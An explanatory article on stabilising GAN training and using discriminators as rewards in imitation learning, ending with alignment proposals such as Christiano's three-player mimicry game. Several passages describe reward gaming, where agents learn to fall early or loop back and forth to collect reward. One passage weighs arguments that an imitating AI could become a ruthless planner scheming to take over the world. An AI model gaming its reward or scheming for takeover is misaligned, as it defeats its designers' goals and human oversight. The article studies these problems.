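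Their remedy is to distort images at random before the discriminator sees them. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, describes the method as applying 18 kinds of transformation to real and generated images alike, including during the generator's updates. A measure of overfitting that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) sets how often the distortions occur, so nobody has to tune their strength by hand. The main risk is that the generator learns to produce distorted images itself, which the method is designed to prevent.

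With this change, Karras and colleagues got good results from a few thousand images, often matching the same GAN trained without it on ten times as many. They also improved the best FID on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 5.59 to 2.42, although few people had thought of its 50,000 training images as a small dataset.

### Limiting the discriminator's slope

Many remedies restrict how sharply the discriminator's score can change from one image to another. In *Wasserstein GAN*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) began by replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it travels. Suppose the real data lies along a vertical line in a plane and the generated data along a parallel line offset by $\theta$. The Wasserstein distance is $|\theta|$,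 which falls steadily as the lines get closer, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at $\log 2$ until they coincide.

Nobody can compute the least work directly for images, but a theorem turns it into a problem that a network can approximate:

$$W(p, q) = \max_{f \text{ with slope} \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[f(x)]$$

The function $f$ replaces the discriminator and is called the critic, since it gives an unbounded score instead of classifying. Because its slope is limited, the score has to rise gradually from generated images to real ones, rather than jumping between them and staying flat everywhere else, and the generator can follow that rise. More critic training therefore improves the gradient instead of making it vanish, so Arjovsky and colleagues took five critic steps for each generator step. They found that training became more stable and that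 the critic's loss tracked image quality, which made it useful for monitoring a run.

To enforce the limit, they clipped every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, which they themselves called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. If the range is too wide, the critic takes a long time to train. If it is too narrow, gradients vanish in deep networks. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaces clipping with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the critic's loss:

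$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\left[\left(\|\nabla f(\tilde x)\| - 1\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\tilde x$ is a random point on the straight line between a real and a generated sample. The penalty is zero when the slope is exactly 1. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) points out that this is a soft constraint and that it controls the slope only at the points sampled during training.

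Spectral normalisation builds the limit on slope into the discriminator. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. The method in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) rescales every weight matrix so that its spectral norm is 1. A network's steepest slope is at most the product of its layers' steepest slopes, so with the usual activation functions the discriminator's slope is at most 1 at every input.

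None of these methods flattens the discriminator when the generator matches the data, so they don't stop the circling. Mescheder and colleagues proved that a Wasserstein GAN with a fixed number of critic steps generally fails to converge on the Dirac-GAN. The ideal critic there has slope 1 when the generator is on one side of the data and −1 when it is on the other, and a few gradient steps can't flip the slope at the moment the generator crosses. The version with the gradient penalty also fails, because a slope of 1 still pushes the generator away from the data after it has arrived. Spectral normalisation caps the slope without pulling it to zero, so it presumably has the same weakness. The gradient penalty has still worked well in practice, which Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged but didn't explain.

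What they recommend is a penalty on any slope at all, applied at real samples ($R_1$) or at generated ones ($R_2$):

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\|\nabla_x s(x)\|^2\right], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\|\nabla_x s(x)\|^2\right]$$

where $s$ is the discriminator's unbounded score and $\gamma$ sets the strength. On the Dirac-GAN both reduce to $\gamma\psi^2/2$, which acts as friction on the slope. The same friction in the $xy$ game changes the second update to $y' = y + h(x - \gamma y)$. With $h = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the distance from the solution shrinks to about 1% of its starting value in 100 steps, where without friction it would have grown 1.64 times.

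Mescheder and colleagues extended the proof to general GANs with either penalty. The extended proof assumes that training starts close enough to the solution, the learning rate is small, the generator can match the data exactly, and the discriminator can detect any deviation from it. In their experiments, $R_1$ kept training stable on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1024 by 1024 pixels. Without it, training quickly ended in mode collapse on both.

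An older remedy is to add random noise to real and generated images before they reach the discriminator. Arjovsky and Bottou proposed this because noise thickens the two surfaces until they overlap, which restores a useful gradient. The noise can be phased out during training. On the Dirac-GAN, noise also makes training converge instead of circling. *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021) cites a derivation of the gradient penalty as an approximation to added noise. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, still gives noise and zero-centred penalties as the two ways to make GAN training converge near the solution.

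### Changing how the networks update

Other remedies change the updates rather than the discriminator. One gives the two networks different learning rates, so that the discriminator can keep up with a slowly changing generator. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) proves that this converges to a local Nash equilibrium, provided that the discriminator converges to a minimum of its loss for any fixed generator. The Dirac-GAN doesn't meet that condition, because unless $\theta$ is exactly 0, a steeper discriminator always separates the two points better, so there is no best slope to converge to. Mescheder and colleagues found that different learning rates didn't help with the Dirac-GAN.

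Metz and colleagues proposed unrolling, in which each generator update takes the discriminator's response into account. The training program simulates $K$ discriminator updates, evaluates the generator's loss against the resulting discriminator, and computes the gradient through the simulated updates. The real discriminator then takes one ordinary step. In the $xy$ game, one simulated update of size $\eta$ turns $y$ into $y + \eta x$. The first player therefore minimises $x(y + \eta x)$, whose derivative with respect to $x$ is $y + 2\eta x$ instead of $y$. The extra term pulls $x$ towards zero, so unrolling also adds friction, in this case to the generator's updates. Giving the discriminator more real updates between generator steps doesn't have this effect, because the generator's gradient is still computed with the discriminator held fixed.

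With ten simulated updates, the generator in the ring experiment quickly spread over all eight clusters. Metz and colleagues also built a dataset with 1,000 clusters, one for each combination of three handwritten digits. With a discriminator half the size of the generator, the generator covered 628 clusters without unrolling and 817 with ten steps. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the count rose from 31 to 327. Unrolling therefore helps considerably, but the generator still misses clusters, and computing gradients through ten simulated updates takes a lot of computation for large networks.

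*Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026) slows the generator with less computation, by penalising it for moving away from a running average of its own recent versions. On the Dirac-GAN, any positive weight on this penalty provably turns the circling into convergence near the solution. Because the proof covers only a game with two parameters, it is weaker evidence than there now is for penalties on the discriminator.

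### Scoring real and generated samples in pairs

Friction stops the circling but does not remove the traps that Sun and colleagues found. They attribute these traps to the discriminator evaluating each sample separately. It can separate all the real samples from the generated ones with one boundary, and the generator can fool it by moving every sample just across the boundary at the same place.

The relativistic loss compares each generated sample with a real one, so it depends on the difference between their scores. In the example with two data points, this raises the loss for a fully collapsed generator from −0.48 to −0.35. The loss while one sample crosses the empty space is also −0.35, so there is no longer a barrier. Sun and colleagues proved that from any arrangement of samples there is a path to a perfect match with the data along which the relativistic loss never rises.

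*The relativistic discriminator* (2018), which proposed the general idea, reported better image quality and stability without extra computation, but its experiments used only one random seed. The proof about traps is a better reason to use the loss, although it shows only that a path exists, and gradient descent may not follow it.

Huang and colleagues proved that pairing alone doesn't always make training converge. In the Dirac-GAN, all the real data sits at 0, so the real sample's score is always 0 and subtracting it changes nothing. The two parameters circle exactly as before. Pairing removes the traps and a zero-centred penalty removes the circling, so it makes sense to use both.

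### R3GAN

R3GAN, which Huang and colleagues presented in January 2025 as a modern baseline, trains its discriminator to minimise the relativistic loss plus both $R_1$ and $R_2$.

The convergence argument for the relativistic loss follows the one for ordinary GANs. Near the solution, a matrix of derivatives describes how a small error in both networks' parameters changes over time. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, the error shrinks. In the Dirac-GAN without a penalty, the real parts are zero, so the parameters circle the solution. Huang and colleagues proved that with either $R_1$ or $R_2$, the real parts are also negative for the relativistic loss, under similar assumptions.

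In theory one of the two penalties should therefore be enough. They tested this with small networks on the 1,000 combinations of three digits:

| Loss | Clusters covered | KL divergence from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Original, $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.93 |
| Relativistic, $R_1$ only | training diverged | – |
| Original, $R_1$ only | training diverged | – |

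Changing $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100 did not stop the relativistic loss with $R_1$ alone from diverging. When training diverged, the discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded. The proof applies only near the solution, and early in training the generated images are far from the real ones, so a penalty at real images hardly affects the discriminator's behaviour at generated ones. The two rows where training succeeded separate the effects fairly cleanly. Using both penalties made training stable, and the relativistic loss recovered the 307 missing clusters.

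On a dataset of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, the GAN that Huang and colleagues started from, and 4.98 for a latent diffusion model that needs 200 passes. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, R3GAN scored 2.09 in one pass, against 2.23 for EDM, a diffusion model that needs 79. Recall estimates how much of the variety in the real images the generated ones cover. R3GAN's recall on the same ImageNet task was 0.59, above the 0.48 of an earlier large GAN and slightly below the roughly 0.63 that many diffusion models reach.

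The new loss accounts for only a small part of the improvement in FID. In shorter runs on the faces, StyleGAN2 scored 7.52. Removing its special-purpose tricks raised this to 12.46, adding the new loss lowered it to 11.65, and a modern network architecture lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues argue that the loss matters because it made training stable enough to drop the tricks and change the architecture. They did not test it on ImageNet at higher resolution or on text-to-image generation.

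### Which failures are solved for images

Hyun and colleagues and Lin and colleagues later answered part of that question by combining the relativistic loss with the two penalties on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. To save computation, they estimated the slope by comparing the discriminator's scores for an image and a slightly noisy copy of it. Hyun and colleagues measured a recall of 0.572, against 0.525 for the best one-pass diffusion-type model in their comparison. *GAS* (2025) uses the R3GAN loss to train a faster sampler for diffusion models. So circling, vanishing gradients and severe mode collapse are largely solved for image datasets of reasonable size.

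Training is still less stable with large networks. Hyun and colleagues found that a learning rate that worked for their small model caused the next larger one to diverge. At the same learning rate, a wider network's output changes more, so each network changes too fast for the other to adapt. Diffusion models can often use the same settings at every size. When Hyun and colleagues made their GAN's learning rate inversely proportional to the network's width, larger models consistently did better. FID scaled as training computation to the power −0.456, so doubling the computation lowered FID by about 27%. Enlarging the discriminator helped more than enlarging the generator, as one might expect, since the generator learns only through the discriminator.

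Lin and colleagues identified another cause of instability that the penalties don't address. The adversarial loss determines which images the generator should produce overall, but not which noise vector should become which image. Infinitely many assignments are equally good, and the generator keeps drifting among them while the discriminator has to keep adapting. Adding a loss term for the distance between each noise vector and its image favours one assignment. In a one-dimensional test, the generator with this term learned the same assignment from every random start, while ordinary GANs learned different ones. If the term's weight is too small, training can get stuck, and if it is too large, the generator copies its noise, so Lin and colleagues reduce the weight as training goes on. With this term, they trained a standard transformer that had previously diverged to an FID of 2.38.

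Memorisation is less clearly solved, because it depends on the amount of training data. Researchers use R3GAN on small datasets, such as the embryo microscope images in *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025). Huang and colleagues suggest that penalising the discriminator's slope at both real and generated images may reduce overfitting, since the two slopes tend to diverge when the discriminator starts to memorise. However, even a smoother discriminator cannot learn about kinds of image that its training set lacks.

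## Using a discriminator as the reward for an agent

Robots, like language models, need the discriminator's output as a reward instead of its gradient. A robot's motor commands can change by tiny amounts, but their effect depends on the physical world or a simulator, and the chain rule would need derivatives of those physics too. The policy therefore usually learns by policy gradient. *ADP* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to walk, is a typical example. The discriminator's loss does not pass back through the simulated physics, so the discriminator influences the policy only through the reward.

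Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator directly, using supervised learning to train a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. But a small mistake can take the agent into a situation that the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake, and the errors compound. A discriminator also scores the situations that the agent's own actions lead to, so the agent can learn to avoid drifting from the demonstrator's behaviour.

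### A new classifier in every round

This idea is ten years older than GANs. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to teach a program to drive without writing down how to trade off speed, lane choice and safety. They assumed that the expert's unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, such as which lane the car is in and how close the next car is. A policy's feature expectations are the discounted totals of those features:

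$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes later moments count less. The policy's expected total reward is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. If two policies have almost the same feature expectations, they earn almost the same reward whatever the weights are, so the agent can match the expert's performance without anyone knowing $w$. The algorithm works as follows.

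1. Start with a random policy and measure its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights $w$ that separate the expert's feature expectations from those of every policy so far by the widest margin. A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, can do this.
3. If the margin is below a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Train a new policy to its optimum with $w \cdot \phi$ as the reward, add it to the list and return to step 2.

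Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop terminates and that at least one policy on the list then scores within $\epsilon$ of the expert on the expert's own reward.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a highway simulator with five driving styles, each demonstrated for two minutes. A careful style avoided collisions, and an aggressive one hit as many cars as possible. The learned policies imitated all five. The collision feature averaged 0.117 in the aggressive demonstration and 0.133 for the learned policy, while for the careful style both were almost zero. The classifier's weight on collisions was positive for the aggressive style (0.234) and negative for the careful one (−0.077). These weights make sense, but Abbeel and Ng stress that the method need not recover the expert's true reward. They also chose the final policies by inspection.

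Step 2 uses every earlier policy, not just the latest. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay on Arbital by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains that if the classifier were trained only against the current policy, the two could cycle indefinitely, much as the two networks in a GAN can cycle around their solution. The essay adds that the method can never do better than the expert and copies every quirk that a linear classifier can measure. Imitation can also reward the wrong thing. Suppose a human player sometimes collects a star in a video game and the agent can't learn to. The classifier may then reward collecting stars, and the agent may end up with few points even though it could have matched the human's score another way.

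### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Abbeel and Ng's method needs a full run of reinforcement learning in every round, and its classifier can detect only differences in features chosen in advance. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL; Ho and Ermon, 2016) replaced the linear classifier with a neural network and the full run with a single policy update.

GAIL compares occupancy measures. The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ records how often policy $\pi$ is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$, again with later moments discounted. Only one policy has any given occupancy measure, so an agent that matches the expert's has copied the expert exactly. If $D(s,a)$ is the probability that a pair comes from the expert, the objective is

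$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. This is the GAN game with an optional bonus for entropy $H$, the randomness of the policy's actions. As in a GAN, an optimal discriminator turns the first two terms into a Jensen–Shannon divergence plus a constant, this time between the two occupancy measures. One round of training has four steps.

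1. Run the current policy and record what it does. On the larger simulated robots, Ho and Ermon collected 50,000 situation–action pairs per round.
2. Take one gradient step that raises $D$ on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the agent's.
3. Give each of the agent's pairs the reward $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$, using the updated discriminator.
4. Take one policy-gradient step towards actions with a higher total of future reward. A limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies keeps a noisy gradient from changing the policy too much.

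Ho and Ermon ran 500 such rounds on most robots and 1,500 on the humanoid. The experts were policies that they had trained on each task's true reward, which they hid from the imitators. They kept only about 50 pairs from each demonstration. The average true rewards were:

| Simulated robot | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
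| | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | |
| Half-cheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | |
| Ant (four legs) | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | |

GAIL needed only four demonstrations to hop at expert level, whereas behavioral cloning needed 25 to come close. But GAIL did badly on Reacher, a simple arm that moves its tip to a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL's average score was −67, worse than the −43 from random actions, while cloning scored −11.

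The comparison also favours GAIL somewhat. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that Ho and Ermon kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make the task harder, and that cloning is competitive when it gets the full recordings. GAIL also needs fewer demonstrations but more practice in the simulator. At 50,000 state-action pairs per round, 500 rounds take 25 million steps, which Ho and Ermon found comparable to learning from the true reward.

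### What remains when imitation succeeds

As in a GAN, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere once the agent matches the expert. Every action then earns $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$, so the reward no longer favours one action over another. This doesn't matter if the goal is only to produce a policy, but it means the final discriminator is not much use for training another agent, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The discriminator has also had no recent training on bad behaviour, because the agent has stopped producing any.

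The reward does not fade in this way if the positive examples show only the desired outcome. *Learning Rewards*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, describes a classifier whose positive examples are successful final states and whose negative examples include every state the agent visits. Suppose success is a single category that makes up all of the positive examples and a share $q$ of the negative ones. With equal numbers of each, the classifier's best output for success is $1/(1+q)$, which is still 0.5 if the agent succeeds every time. Failures appear only among the negatives and score 0, so success still earns more. The slides cite a robot experiment with 50 demonstrations in which direct imitation succeeded 26% of the time and reinforcement learning with such a classifier succeeded 62% of the time.

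A discriminator trained on whole demonstrations can also retain a reward, if it has the right form. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) starts from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. This method assumes that the expert chooses a course of action $\tau$ with probability $e^{R(\tau)}/Z$, where $R$ is its total reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The expert therefore usually acts well and rarely makes mistakes that greatly reduce the reward.

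Unlike an image generator, a policy gives the probability $q(\tau)$ of its own actions, so Finn and colleagues put it directly into the discriminator:

$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}/Z}{e^{R(\tau)}/Z + q(\tau)}, \qquad \log\frac{D(\tau)}{1 - D(\tau)} = R(\tau) - \log Z - \log q(\tau)$$

The network only has to learn $R$ and $Z$. Finn and colleagues proved that training this discriminator is equivalent to fitting the reward by maximum likelihood. An agent rewarded with the expression on the right maximises $R$ plus the entropy of its own behaviour.

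Suppose the expert takes route A 80% of the time and route B 20%, while the agent starts by taking A 20% of the time and B 80%. With an optimal discriminator, the agent receives a reward of $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$ for A and −1.39 for B. Once the agent also takes A 80% of the time, its reward is 0 for both routes. The learned $R$ is still 1.39 higher for A than for B, because it depends on how often the expert takes each route, not on how often the agent does. GAIL learns a similar ratio but never separates $R$ from the agent's probabilities $q$, so it has only the combined reward, which no longer favors A once the agent matches the expert.

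### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues were the first to test this kind of discriminator. Scoring whole trajectories worked only on a simple pendulum, because the discriminator easily overfitted. They therefore scored single steps, in a method called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL):

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

At the optimum, $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking action $a$. A new agent could use $f$ to copy the expert, but $f$ would reward the same actions even if circumstances had changed.

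Demonstrations fit many different rewards, partly because of reward shaping. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged, because the additions at successive steps cancel except for terms that depend on the first and last states. If the environment changes so that the same action leads somewhere else, a shaped reward assigned to actions can lead the agent to choose the wrong ones.

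AIRL gives the shaping its own network:

$$f(s, a, s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

Here $g$ depends only on the situation, and $h$ accounts for the shaping. Fu and colleagues proved that $g$ recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if the environment is deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the situation.

"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (AIRL) tested whether a learned reward could be reused on a changed body. AIRL learned a reward from a healthy simulated ant, and a new policy was then trained on that reward in an ant with two legs shrunk and disabled. The new policy turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, scoring 130. Training on the true reward gave 316, and the policy that GAIL had learned on the healthy ant scored −59 on the disabled one. The AIRL reward was therefore reusable, though training on it gave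 less than half the score of training on the true reward.

AIRL did about as well as GAIL when the environment stayed the same. But making the reward depend only on the state can hurt performance, presumably because such a reward can't penalize effort. On the half-cheetah, AIRL scored 892 with this kind of reward and 1,839 with one that could also depend on actions.

*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that the true reward generally cannot be recovered even with complete knowledge of the expert's policy and the environment, but argues that a shaped version of it is enough for imitation. The ambiguity therefore matters mainly to people who want to reuse the reward elsewhere or find out what the expert wanted.

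A discriminator that fails as a reward can still contain useful information. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tried GAIL on a tabletop game in which the player steers a peg to hit a ball. The discriminator's accuracy settled at 55–60%, close to chance, as expected when imitation succeeds, but the agent played poorly. The discriminator had still learned that experts stay close to the ball, since its score fell steadily as the peg moved away. A designer could put this into a hand-written reward.

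### Choosing the reward formula

GAIL rewards the agent with $-\log(1 - D)$. AIRL uses $\log D - \log(1 - D)$, and some other methods use $\log D$ alone. All three increase with $D$, but they have different signs:

| $D$ | $\log D$ | $-\log(1 - D)$ | $\log D - \log(1 - D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

The last column is the discriminator's unbounded score, which estimates the logarithm of the density ratio. The rewards $-\log(1 - D)$ and $\log D$ are the original and non-saturating GAN generator losses with their signs flipped, so the first flattens as $D$ approaches 0 and the second as $D$ approaches 1. As *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes, $-\log(1 - D)$ stays near 0 for behaviour that is clearly not the expert's, so it hardly distinguishes bad actions from much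 worse ones.

The sign of the reward matters when an episode can end early, because the agent normally receives nothing after the end. For example, the hopper's episode ends if it falls. If the discriminator has learned nothing and always outputs 0.5, a reward of $-\log(1 - D)$ gives the agent a total of 693 for staying up for 1,000 steps and 14 for falling after 20. With $\log D$, the totals are −693 and −14, so the agent does best by falling as soon as possible.

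Kostrikov and colleagues ran the positive version of this test with an untrained discriminator and no demonstrations. The hopper reached a true reward of around 1,000, which was about a third of the expert's and better than behavioural cloning. Some of GAIL's success on such tasks may therefore come from the reward formula rather than from what the discriminator learned, although the formula can't account for all of an expert-level score.

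A positive reward is harmful when the agent should finish quickly. In an example from Kostrikov and colleagues, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. Moving from 1 to 2 makes up half of both agents' actions, so $D = 0.5$ and the reward is 0.69. Moving to the goal makes up half of the expert's actions and a quarter of the agent's, so $D = 2/3$ and the reward is 1.10. The expert never goes back, so that move earns 0. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, the direct route earns a total of 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44.

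Retraining the discriminator does not correct this. However many times the agent goes back and forth, moving from 1 to 2 still makes up half of its actions and earns 0.69. The error comes from how the formula treats the end of an episode, which the discriminator does not evaluate.

AIRL's formula can give positive or negative rewards, so it penalises the backward step heavily. But early in training the discriminator easily tells the agent from the expert, which makes most rewards negative, and agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating. Kostrikov and colleagues address this by treating the end of the episode as a separate state, which the discriminator scores like any other. If the expert finishes quickly, this state earns a high reward. In a test on a simulated robot arm with 600 human demonstrations, GAIL's formula failed completely without the change, while their method,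 which includes it, quickly learned to imitate.

The problem still arises in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025), which trains simulated drivers with AIRL's reward and ends the episode when they crash. Earlier work had added a constant 5 to every reward to make survival worthwhile. This raises the reward from −2.2 to 2.8 at $D = 0.1$, but at $D = 0.001$ the reward is still −1.9. A better discriminator can therefore give drivers less reason to avoid collisions. The paper proposes an offset that adapts to the discriminator's accuracy.

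### Discriminator rewards in 2025 and 2026

Discriminator rewards are now common for simulated characters and humanoid robots, usually in a form based on *AMP* (adversarial motion priors, 2021). The designer writes a simple task reward, such as one for walking at a given speed, and the discriminator adds a style reward for moving like a set of recorded motions. The discriminator compares short sequences of body positions, so the recordings don't need to include the muscle or motor commands that produced them. The task reward also lets the agent do things that no recording shows, which pure imitation would discourage.

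*Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the usual style reward. With $u$ for the discriminator's raw score, it is

$$r = \max\left[0,\; 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(u - 1)^2\right]$$

Training pushes $u$ towards 1 on recorded motion and towards −1 on the agent's motion. The reward is 1 when $u = 1$, 0.75 when $u = 0$ and 0 when $u = -1$. Because the reward is never negative, it favours staying upright, which suits a walking robot.

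*Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) is a fairly typical example. It uses separate discriminators for walking and recovering from a fall, which compare sequences of five states and train with a gradient penalty. The policy usually learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. *MimicKit* (2025), a software framework for this kind of work, calls PPO the most common choice for motion control. Other projects reward the agent with the estimated log density ratio. According to *PDM* (2026), one of them used this reward to train whole-body control for a real humanoid.

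The discriminator can also replace hand-tuned weights when the agent must follow a particular motion. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) trains a discriminator to distinguish a list of the errors in a simulated body's joints and position from a list of zeros. As the body gets better at the easy parts of a motion, the discriminator puts more weight on the errors that remain. Researchers have also used discriminator rewards to train a robot policy to imitate another policy, as in *TAD* (2026), and to train language models.

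Adversarial training is not always the best way to imitate an expert. Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, tuned a range of methods in the same setup and mainly recommended considering non-adversarial ones. *SR-Reward* (2025) adds that no theory guarantees better results from adversarial training than from learning a reward first and a policy afterwards. As in image GANs, the discriminator can also become too accurate to guide the agent, which *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes as a key challenge for these methods.

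Another drawback is that every new policy needs a newly trained discriminator and access to all the recorded motions. *FMP* (2026) describes recent work that avoids this by training a generative model, such as a diffusion model, on the motions in advance. The model is then frozen and used to reward any number of agents for motions that are likely under the model. As with any frozen reward, an agent can exploit the model's errors.

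## The proposal to learn human preferences by an adversarial game

The robot discriminators described so far learn what a demonstrator does. Alignment researchers have proposed using the same kind of game to teach an agent what people want from it. Their proposals differ in what the second network, here called the evaluator, learns to predict. In some versions it predicts whether a human produced a given behaviour, as in GAIL, and in others whether a human would reward it. The two kinds of evaluator can have nearly the same code, but they train agents to behave quite differently.

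### Matching people and maximising their approval

Suppose people answer a question with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. When people judge the answers, they approve of A 90% of the time and B 60% of the time.

An agent that trains against a discriminator ends up with the same 80/20 split. People approve of its answers at an average rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, the same rate as for human answers. An agent that maximises predicted approval always answers A and gets 0.90. Maximising is better in this example because it drops the answer that people like less. Training against the discriminator preserves B because the discriminator compares how often answers occur, and humans sometimes answer B.

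The KL penalty gives a policy somewhere between the two. With a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a reward $r$, the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model copies people's 80/20 split and the reward is the approval rate, the agent answers A 84% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

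Matching is more common than it may sound. Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, points out that image classifiers copy the people who labelled the images and translation systems copy human translators, though few researchers call this imitation.

Imitation appeals as a safe approach to alignment because a perfect copy of a person never does anything the person wouldn't do. Christiano writes in another essay, *Against mimicry*, that such a copy won't devise an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless the person would do so in its place. Cohen and Hutter (2025) still defend a similar view in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They consider six arguments that an advanced supervised learner trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails.

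One such argument is that superhuman planning may be simpler to learn than planning with human limits, so a network might become a dangerous planner before it becomes a good imitator. The obvious reply is that a ruthless planner would have behaved very differently from the people in the data, so the data should quickly rule it out as a model of them. This reply seems strong for an ideal learner that weighs every hypothesis against the evidence, but it is weaker for a neural network, which may learn crude approximations before it gets the details right.

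### When the agent can't match

*Against mimicry* rejects simple imitation, for a different reason. People and machines have different abilities, so an agent often can't match a person exactly, and the closest match may be useless. Suppose that a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about 3 seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot then imitates the person best by knocking the pile over every time.

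The GAN objective leads to the same result. If the robot always stacks slowly, which the person never does, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum of 0.69 and the best discriminator is always right. If the robot always fails, the divergence falls to 0.59 and the best discriminator is right 97.5% of the time. The adversarial reward therefore pushes the robot towards failing, even though the designers want it to stack slowly and successfully.

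Christiano's response to this problem is the first of the adversarial proposals for alignment. His essay *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, from about 2015, builds on Abbeel and Ng's method and on the GAN, which was then new. Its one addition is that the person giving the demonstrations tries to make them easy to imitate.

The game has three players. Hugh is a human, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is another AI system that acts as the discriminator. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt some task, such as writing an explanation of a given quality. Eva looks at the two results and guesses which one is Arthur's. If she is right, she receives 1 and Arthur receives −1, and if she is wrong, the payoffs are reversed. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur, but he must always accomplish the task.

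In the block example, Hugh would slow down to 10 seconds and take care never to drop a block. A slow robot could then pass for Hugh, but only if it succeeded. The same method works for the video game in which the human sometimes collects a star but the agent can't learn to. In his Arbital essay on Abbeel and Ng, Christiano suggests that the human player inspect the classifier, notice that it treats stars as a sign of a human, and stop collecting them. The classifier then trains again and has to find some other difference. With a linear classifier, the player could perhaps read the weights.

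Hugh can adapt like this only if he can understand Eva, which makes her job harder than an ordinary discriminator's. Christiano lists a few ways to help him. Eva could give feedback detailed enough for Hugh to learn by trial and error, be a transparent model, or learn to explain her judgements. Hugh could also use AI assistants to produce behaviour that looks like Arthur's.

### What the agent can learn this way

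Christiano calls the limit of this method the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities, which is roughly what both can do in the same way. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, each can cross a room, but the intersection of their abilities includes no way to move.

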